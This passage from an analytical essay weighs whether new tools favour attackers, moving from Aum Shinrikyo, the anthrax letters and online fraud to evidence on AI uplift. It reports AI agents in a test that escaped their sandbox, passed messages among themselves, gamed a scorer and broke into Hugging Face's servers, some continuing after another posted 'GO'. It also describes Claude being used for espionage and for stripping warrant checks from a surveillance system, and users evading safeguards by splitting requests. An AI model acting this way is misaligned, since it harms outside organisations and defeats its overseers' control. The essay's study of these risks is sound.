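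But if a new tool raised the chance of success from one in 50 to one in ten, the poison would kill ten people on average and the choice would reverse. Terrorists' long preference for guns and bombs is therefore good evidence that other weapons have been unreliable, but weaker evidence that terrorists don't want them.

Old tools can also do enormous damage. In 2003 a man used petrol to set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people with knives and four airliners. They had to train a few pilots, but other people had built and fuelled the planes. Passengers and airlines adapted quickly. Passengers on the fourth plane heard about the earlier crashes by telephone and fought back little more than an hour after the first, and airlines soon fitted reinforced cockpit doors.

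### Three attacks with unusual weapons

In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon, the Rajneeshees, contaminated restaurant salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) counts 751 people who fell ill, most of them linked to ten restaurants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* reports that 45 went to hospital. Nobody died. The attack was a trial run for a plan to keep local people from voting in a county election, but the Rajneeshees never won control of the county.

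Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with imprisoned members. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little experience with bacteria. The cult sprayed what it believed were deadly germs and toxins in and around Tokyo about ten times. Apparently no one fell ill, not even members who accidentally inhaled the material.

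Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, though some counts give 12 dead.

In autumn 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), five people died, 17 others fell ill and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution. One contaminated postal centre stayed closed for more than two years. The department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

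That conclusion has never been tested at trial. The FBI had earlier spent a long time investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the genetic evidence was consistent with a flask in Ivins's care but didn't rule out other sources. The report takes no position on his guilt. The case against him also rests on his late nights in the laboratory, his emails and his behaviour.

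| | Rajneeshees, 1984 | Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Anthrax letters, 2001 (official account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | A commune with its own laboratory | About 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars | One man's access to an army laboratory |
| Skill | Modest | Some scientific training, mostly in other fields | Rare expertise |
| Aim | To keep voters at home | To bring on the apocalypse and defeat enemies | To save a failing vaccine programme |
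| Result | 751 ill, no deaths | No known illness from germs; at least 20 deaths from chemical weapons | 5 deaths, 17 others ill |

The total of at least 20 deaths comes from *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) and also covers an earlier sarin attack and several attempted assassinations.

### Skill, money and motive

Aum had far more money and people than a single scientist, but its germs killed nobody. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes its failure as a sign that biological weapons may be much harder to make than many people had claimed. Bleek agrees that they are harder to make than people often suggest, and stresses the practical knowledge scientists gain by working with living organisms. But he also blames the cult's bungling. Its members had a short attention span and searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for plans of an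 earthquake machine. A more competent group might get further, and governments have, as the Soviet programme showed.

Most attempts to use biological weapons end early. A database of cases from 1900 to 1998, compiled by the researcher Seth Carus and summarised by A.T. Still University, lists 25 individuals or groups outside governments with a serious interest in these weapons. Eight obtained or developed one, five are thought to have used one, and two caused significant harm.

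According to the official account, the person who sent the anthrax letters had both the ability and the motive for such an attack. Amodei's argument that the two rarely go together may be right as a rule, but the man this account blames was an exception, and he worked in a laboratory that existed to protect people from anthrax. He was skilled enough not to need help from a new tool. The Department of Justice describes him as one of very few researchers in the country who could have made such pure spores, yet investigators still took years to identify him.

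Defences against outsiders can help an insider. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used a cockpit door reinforced against hijackers to lock out his captain, then flew the plane into a mountain, killing himself and the 149 others on board.

If Ivins was guilty, however, he probably didn't want to kill as many people as he could. His alleged motive was to revive interest in anthrax vaccines, and the first letters included advice to take penicillin, though the later ones did not. None of the three cases combined expert skill with a wish to kill without limit. Aum had that wish and kept trying for about five years despite repeated failures, which suggests that such groups may not lose interest. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

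E-International Relations notes that no wave of imitators followed Aum, despite widespread fears of one. Islamic State later made mustard gas and used it in Iraq and Syria, but it controlled cities at the time and killed far more people with guns and bombs. Although biological knowledge has become much easier to find since 1995, no private group is known to have built a programme as large as Aum's.

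### Online fraud and stolen cars

Ordinary crime is a better test of the bad-actor claim because it happens often enough to measure. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, compared with 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Reported losses in 2025 exceeded $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent from 2024 (AARP, 2026). Investment fraud was the largest category in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), with $8.6 billion in reported losses.

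The total covers all internet crime, including stolen data and extortion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts losses from online fraud alone at $17.7 billion across about 453,000 complaints, or roughly $39,000 each.

Some of the growth reflects better reporting and people doing more online. Reported losses have risen almost twentyfold from about $1.1 billion in 2015, while American online retail sales rose only about three and a half times, to roughly $1.2 trillion. The comparison is rough because most fraud has nothing to do with shopping, but it suggests that fraud grew faster than ordinary online business. Reported losses had already grown about tenfold by 2022, before chatbots could have contributed much.

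Fraud suits the internet because each attempt takes almost no time or money. If one person in 100,000 would believe a particular lie, a swindler who knocked on 50 doors a day would need about five and a half years to reach 100,000 people and could expect one victim. By email, he can reach a million people in an afternoon and expect ten. An honest shop can also send a million emails, but it doesn't depend on finding such rare customers. The swindler may live in a country whose police won't arrest him. His victims also often make the payments themselves, so banks have more trouble telling those payments from ordinary ones.

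Technology has also made some crimes harder to commit. An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting without the right electronic key, and the European Union made the device compulsory in new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimate that it reduced car theft by 40 per cent.

To separate the immobilizer's effect from other causes of falling crime, the study used the fact that the rule applied to cars according to when they were made. It also accounted for thieves switching from protected cars to older ones. An earlier version, *The engine immobilizer*, used Dutch data from 1995 to 2008 and put the reduction at 50 per cent, so the size of the estimate depends on the method. Preventing one theft meant fitting immobilizers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in total, which is less than most stolen cars are worth.

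Immobilisers work even if the owner is careless, and the law made them standard in every new car. By contrast, people targeted by fraud have to recognise each new lie for themselves. Thieves have learned to get around immobilisers by copying or relaying the signals from some electronic keys, but this takes equipment and some skill, which keeps many amateurs out.

The United States never made immobilisers compulsory, and Kia and Hyundai left these cheap devices out of many of the cars they sold there. Around 2021, videos showing how to steal these cars spread on social media, and many teenagers tried it. Insurance claims for theft of the two makes rose more than tenfold between 2020 and 2023. The videos made cars without immobilisers much easier for amateurs to steal, but they were almost no help with cars that had them.

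### What does the absence of a catastrophe prove?

Since 1945, no individual or private group has killed a million people in an attack. As with nuclear war, this doesn't show that the yearly risk is small, but it does set an upper limit. If the chance of such an attack is p each year, independently of other years, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians often reject a value of p if it would make the observed record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the largest value they would keep, which is close to

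p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if no such attack has happened in a given number of years, the 95 per cent upper limit on the yearly rate is about 3 divided by that number. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 80 years, the limit is 3/80, or 3.75 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such attack in the next ten years would be about 32 per cent. The record is also compatible with a rate of almost zero, and we can't tell from it which rate is closer to the truth.

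The record of past attacks can count against very high estimates. In 2008 an American commission said that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, unless the world acted urgently. It worried mainly about nuclear and biological weapons. The worst attacks of that kind before the deadline were a few poisoned letters, which killed nobody. An even chance over five years implies a rate of about 13 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of no serious attack between the end of 2008 and the end of 2026 would be only about 8 per cent. The commission could reply that governments did act.

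The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, whereas the bad-actor claim is that new tools keep giving more people the ability to kill on a huge scale. If that claim is right, the record of the 1950s is weak evidence about the risk in the 2020s. If the annual risk had doubled every ten years, for example, most of the total risk would fall in the last two decades. Eighty years without an attack would then be compatible with a present risk of nearly 20 per cent a year, about five times the limit calculated for a constant risk.

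A further difficulty is that if an attack had killed everyone, nobody would be here to examine the record, so any observer will find no human extinction in it, however high the risk has been. On this view, we can't infer anything about the risk of extinction from human survival. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that this goes too far. A prisoner who survives 50 marksmen could not have observed her own death, but she still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning applies to humanity's past.

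An attack that killed a million people would be known worldwide, so its absence from the record is evidence that such attacks are rare. Smaller attacks provide more evidence. In 2013 Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used the sizes of thousands of terrorist attacks to estimate how likely one as deadly as 11 September had been. They put the chance of at least one such attack between 1968 and 2007 at 11 to 35 per cent, which makes 11 September less of an outlier than it seemed. But their method assumes that future attacks will follow the pattern of past ones, nearly all of which used guns or bombs.

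### Which version of the claim fits the record?

Over the same decades, new technology made fraud easier and ordinary cars harder to steal, so the record doesn't support the claim that new tools generally favour people who mean harm. Offenders gained most where they could make many attempts with little effort and each victim had to defend themselves separately.

The narrower version of the claim, that amateurs gain most, fits fraud and the unprotected American cars. The history of mass killing gives it little support. Even Aum, a rich and determined cult, failed with germ weapons, and the official suspect in the anthrax attacks was an expert. But Aum's failure is only partly reassuring. The cult had plenty of motive, money and persistence and mainly lacked skill, so its failure would be a poor guide to the future if a new tool could supply that skill.

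## What has AI changed so far?

A group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons failed, could now ask a chatbot what it was doing wrong. Researchers can partly test whether the answers would help by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing what they achieve. The results differ widely between biology, computer security and persuasion. They also go out of date quickly, because running and publishing a trial often takes longer than releasing a new model.

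### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

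The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). AI didn't visibly help beginners to finish, but nine successes are too few to establish much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. A trial this small had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, roughly a tripling of the success rate.

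The results showed signs of a smaller benefit. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group had got that far. In growing cells, the simplest of the central tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and they did so about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or chemicals for the harder work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI fell during the trial.

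Models from the same year looked much stronger in written tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models beat a baseline of PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on some biology questions. They also outperformed experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. But good written advice doesn't give a beginner manual skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

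Developers are less reassuring about newer models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that tests of its 2025 models clearly showed they couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that the company can no longer say this of its current models. Anthropic therefore put stronger restrictions on Claude Fable 5. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports Anthropic's safety tests, says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

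These warnings are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues gave beginners models from mid-2025 and counted the laboratory work they finished. Anthropic is mainly worried about skilled, well-funded people using models released about a year later, and its evidence comes from testing the models rather than from watching anyone succeed in a laboratory. Saying that a danger can't be ruled out is also weaker than saying it exists. Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so neither the trial nor the warnings establish whether beginners now get more help.

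Anthropic also describes five cases in which people used its models for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. All five involved working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which the company judged helped mostly with clerical tasks. In another case, a customer of a hidden reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. These scientists already had training, and some had access to suitable laboratories, so we can learn very little from these cases about an angry loner.

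### Attacks on computers

AISI tests models' hacking ability by having them attack simulated company networks. An attack on one network, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's 2026 tests, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Models have improved just as fast on separate, shorter problems. No model could solve AISI's expert-level problems before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them.

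The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because no defenders are watching, and the model starts with a foothold inside and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside assessment of OpenAI's newest model, concludes that attackers could use it to threaten real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious flaws, though it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. This is reassuring for organisations with excellent security, but many hospitals and small firms don't have it.

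Real attackers were using AI this way before either model existed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered the group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless on their own.

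Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the practical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one part of the operation, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks.

The gain in successful attacks was probably smaller, since Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. GTG-1002 was also well funded and professionally run, so it is an example of AI helping people who were already capable.

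Anthropic's 2026 report says that attackers of every kind the company investigated had taken up this way of working. They included several individuals who wanted money and a political activist who used stolen access to AI models. Each ran a campaign against many victims that Anthropic judged would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. One criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In these cases, unlike GTG-1002's, AI seems to have done the work of colleagues the attacker didn't have.

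Anthropic sees only what people do with its own products, and it has a commercial interest in appearing both powerful and careful. It also chose the most striking cases. These are good evidence that such attacks now happen, but we can't use them to estimate how common the attacks are.

### Persuasion, fraud and surveillance

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The 19 canvassers came from a British firm, and the median one had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. AI was also nearly three times as effective at getting people to donate real money to charity. The people it talked to rated it above the canvassers on all seven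 qualities that the researchers thought might encourage giving, including how much concrete information it offered about what a donation would achieve.

The conversations were in writing, which put the canvassers at a disadvantage because most of them presumably rely on their voice or their presence on a doorstep. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas most people delete messages from strangers. Still, the result suggests that anyone who gets a reply can now afford a better persuader than most organisations could hire. This helps charities as well as swindlers, but a swindler usually needs a long conversation with each victim, and AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

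Evidence from actual fraud is more limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme to get jobs fraudulently, and its 2026 successor describes a network of fake dating apps. These cases show that fraudsters use AI, but neither report can show how much less they would have stolen without it. The FBI's figures can't show this either, because reported losses from internet crime were already growing quickly before chatbots existed.

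Governments that spy on their own people have gained too. Anthropic found that a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali, had used Claude to do most of the engineering on a national surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a report on any phone number. The case fits Amodei's fear that AI will leave rulers needing fewer people who might refuse orders. Anthropic closed his account, which stopped his work with Claude, but the system runs on local computers and could continue without Anthropic's permission.

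### How much time do safeguards buy?

The safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, roughly matched the best closed models from February on short tasks and a closed model from November 2025 on simulated networks. AISI therefore puts the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

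The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. It occasionally refused a task, but usually complied when the testers asked again.

If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in April 2026, open models would have caught up with them between August and November. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict this, because those two models were an unusually large advance. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supports the warning. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, which helped with attacks without objecting, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

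Some people get around the safeguards much sooner. One Iranian user made ten openly malicious requests and Claude refused nine, but the safeguards worked less well when he split the job into small pieces across several sessions. After Anthropic banned a platform that gave biologists covert access to its models, the operator was back within days. The platform also began using a competitor's more permissive model for any request that Claude would refuse.

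Safeguards can reduce harm even when people evade them. The bird flu researcher kept working but got much weaker help. A delay of several months is also long enough to repair many software flaws, if somebody looks for them, but much too short for a hospital to replace equipment that nobody can update.

AISI's figures apply only to hacking, and the delay in biology could be longer or shorter. Developers of open biological models can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this works well for models of proteins, but that someone with the model may be able to undo it with further training.

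### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and nobody there had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

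The test had 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Some of those stuck on the unsolved tasks found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and then a way to get online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. Over several days, agents used previously unknown flaws, along with passwords they had found on the internet, to take control of some of Hugging Face's servers.

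METR's investigators, who later examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had given a slightly different explanation in July, reporting that the models were looking for answers to the test. The agents had a general way to produce the answers within four hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

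Accounts of technological danger that start from human motives have trouble explaining this case. When we estimate how many people might attempt mass killing, the expected number of attackers is zero if nobody has the motive, but this attack happened even though nobody had a motive for it. Screening customers wouldn't have helped, since the user was the developer itself. The agents had a goal, a great deal of ability, and limits they could get past.

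The number of agents also mattered, much as the number of people does in the unilateralist's curse. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from copying private data. But one agent's refusal didn't prevent the others from acting. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems, then continued after another posted "GO".

People contributed to the incident without meaning harm. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When agents overloaded the software store in early July, the people leading the response didn't know what the earlier signs meant. They repaired the store, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls this a failure to act on several warnings.

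OpenAI also had protections that would probably have helped, but it had left them off these tests, partly to measure what its models could do. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and controls its customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its existing system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

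The published investigations don't establish that the race between AI companies caused the incident. In its account, OpenAI describes poor communication and missing safeguards but doesn't say whether anyone was in a hurry. METR examined the agents' behaviour, but the terms of its investigation excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during one training run and that the training had reinforced them.

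Similar incidents elsewhere suggest that they can happen without commercial rivalry. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported that month. AISI then found that agents in one of its own routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI sells no models, although it may feel pressure to keep up with companies that do. Its October follow-up examined why Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack outsiders through the software they rely on.

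Newer models may be more prone to carrying out attacks that nobody requested. In September, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation harmed nobody, and the filters would presumably have stopped some of these attacks.

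The gap claim fits the Hugging Face incident a little better than the bad-actor claim, because the agents' abilities had outgrown the measures meant to contain them. But even kinder or more patient staff would have needed to know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI's remedies are mostly organisational. For example, staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

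### Have novices gained more than experts?

In biology, there is no good evidence that AI has given unskilled people dangerous abilities. Hong and colleagues found at most a modest benefit for beginners, and the worrying cases since then involve trained scientists. Computer crime looks different, since Anthropic's 2025 misuse report describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who used AI to make and sell ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays.

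In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each user's risk based on apparent intentions and skill, the help the model gave, and the possible damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study period to 56 per cent in the second. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation.

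We would expect a weak correlation if AI were making up for a lack of skill, but the correlation doesn't prove that it is. Guru and colleagues didn't measure what the same people could have done without AI. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users still wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious programs. Only 54 of the 832 used AI to move between machines inside a victim's network, and these tended to be the most dangerous.

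The difference between biology and computing probably depends on how much of the job AI can do by itself. A beginner in a laboratory still has to carry out each step by hand, so he can ruin an experiment even with perfect advice. A hacker can hand most of the work to AI, and a novice who lets AI run a whole written conversation may persuade as well as a professional who does the same. Novices therefore seem to have gained more than experts, relative to what they could do before, in tasks done entirely on a computer. Experts can still do more harm, because they choose better targets and notice when the model has made something up. Laboratory robots that take instructions from AI could weaken the protection that manual work now provides in biology.

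### Have attackers gained more than defenders?

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws first. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine government organisations used AI to search their published code. They spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 for each of the 407 possible weaknesses they identified. Some were already known and under control, but others would have let an outsider run programs on government machines. The organisations repaired all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

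The models were only part of the cost, because people had to check the results. Models produced possible flaws much faster than staff could verify them, and poorly planned searches wasted money on unimportant code. As the report puts it, "Finding isn't the same as fixing." The search covered only public code, though the government plans to extend it to private systems. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an incomplete search leaves plenty of flaws for a lone attacker to find.

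Companies try to give defenders a head start. Anthropic studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before releasing it widely, and its verification programme lets security professionals do work that its filters would otherwise block. These arrangements help most if the defenders who get access write widely used software, though they help less for a town council that installs updates late.

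Attackers have meanwhile used AI to weaken a traditional defence, the detection of known malicious software. Security companies used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise a malicious program, because its makers had to produce a new version. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking espionage group had automated this work. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its tools, and altered any that were detected until they passed unnoticed. Altering the tools does not, however, reopen software flaws that defenders have already repaired.

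In computer security, the evidence suggests that well-staffed defenders have kept up with attackers or gained on them, while slow ones have probably fallen behind. It doesn't show that attackers overall have gained more from AI than defenders have. Attackers do seem to have the advantage in fraud, because a software update can't stop people from being deceived, though this conclusion is based more on the nature of the crime than on measured losses. In biology, Hong and colleagues measured how much AI helps with making a virus, but no comparable trial has measured how much it speeds up detecting one or producing a vaccine.

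## What could narrow the gap, and at what cost?

A society is more likely to make rules before a technology does permanent harm if it slows the technology down or speeds up its own rulemaking. It could also try to change what people want, watch them closely enough to stop them from doing harm, or limit the damage they can do. All of these remedies have drawbacks. Close surveillance would do the most to stop lone killers, but it would also give rulers the most power.

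### Changing people

Every society already tries to improve people through moral education. Savulescu and Persson say that campaigns by Al Gore, Friends of the Earth and Oxfam have had some success in showing people the harm they do to others far away or not yet born. But Buddha, Confucius and Socrates were teaching well over two thousand years ago, and Savulescu and Persson call the results since then modest.

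Teaching can work well when it has a narrower aim. In Chicago, Sara Heller and colleagues studied Becoming a Man, a school programme in which teenage boys from poor and violent neighbourhoods practise slowing down before they react. In two randomised trials with several thousand boys, arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50 per cent during the programme, though the effect on arrests faded afterwards. Learning to slow down doesn't necessarily make a boy care more about strangers, so the trials are better evidence that teaching can help prevent street violence than that it can help prevent climate change.

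Savulescu and Persson want to supplement education with moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, genetic selection or engineering, or devices that act on the brain to strengthen people's moral motivation. They argue that a species able to end all worthwhile life on Earth should not ignore any method that might make it safer. They admit that the research has barely begun and may never succeed, and claim only that moral bioenhancement is possible in theory and deserves investigation.

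So far, research has found little that Savulescu and Persson could use. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave 58 men a nasal spray of either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo, then let them entrust money to a stranger. In the oxytocin group, 45 per cent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 per cent in the placebo group. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 677 people in 2020 and found no overall effect. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that oxytocin made people more generous to their own group and more willing to defend it against rivals. If that is right, the hormone strengthens the parochial altruism that Savulescu and Persson hope to overcome.

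Better evidence comes from medicine. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues followed about 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and compared each person's periods on medication with their periods off it. During treatment, the rate of criminal convictions was 32 per cent lower among men and 41 per cent lower among women. Drugs can therefore change morally important behaviour. But these patients had a disorder that makes impulses hard to control, and the drugs aren't known to make anyone care about future generations.

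Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, accepts that a treatment could in principle give everyone the outlook of an environmentalist like Rachel Carson, but he doubts that any real drug would work that way. A drug is more likely to strengthen one ingredient of moral thinking, such as empathy, and leave the others unchanged. A judge with far more empathy for the people in front of her might be less fair to victims she never meets. Agar thinks that attempts to greatly improve moral motivation by biomedical means would almost inevitably make people worse in some such way.

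Flawed people would also have to choose, fund and administer the treatment. Savulescu and Persson call this the bootstrapping problem and reply that the situation is desperate enough to justify the risk. That reply leaves open who would take the drug. If it were voluntary, the people who most need it, such as someone planning a massacre, would have no reason to ask for it. Making it compulsory would let a government decide what its citizens feel, and a malevolent ruler would probably choose to make them obedient rather than kind.

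John Harris objects that such treatment would take away the freedom to do wrong. In a 2011 article he cited *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people able to resist temptation but free to give in, and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one can't help doing. People can resist a moral argument, but not a drug that has removed the wish to do otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answered with a thought experiment about a "God Machine", which reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder. They accept that people would lose the freedom to murder and think the loss is justified. Few people would miss that freedom, but whoever controlled the machine could add to the list of forbidden acts.

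In *Biomedical Moral Enhancement and Moral Progress*, a chapter of their book, Buchanan and Powell argue that advocates of biomedical moral enhancement and the conservatives they oppose both wrongly assume that evolution has set severe and inflexible limits on moral progress. If the same inherited psychology can produce either an exclusive or an inclusive morality, as their theory of adaptive plasticity holds, cultural change has a better chance than biomedical change of making people more inclusive. Cultural change also has a much better record, since European homicide fell and legal slavery ended without biomedical intervention. But cultural gains can disappear when people feel threatened, while a lasting biological change might not, if anyone could make one safely.

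Even a very successful treatment would do little about lone attackers, because if one attacker is enough, the treatment has to reach every one of them. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from them by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to make a new technology ruinous. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the number of willing people is a change of only 0.3 of a step, or a twentieth of the range.

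Better motives would do more to prevent wars than to prevent attacks by individuals, because so few people start wars. Changing the attitudes of a few powerful states is hard, but easier than changing those of nearly every would-be killer. Bostrom points out that an arms race would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

### Slowing the technology

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing this work deliberately. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter asks for the ability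 to slow down, not for a pause. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one.

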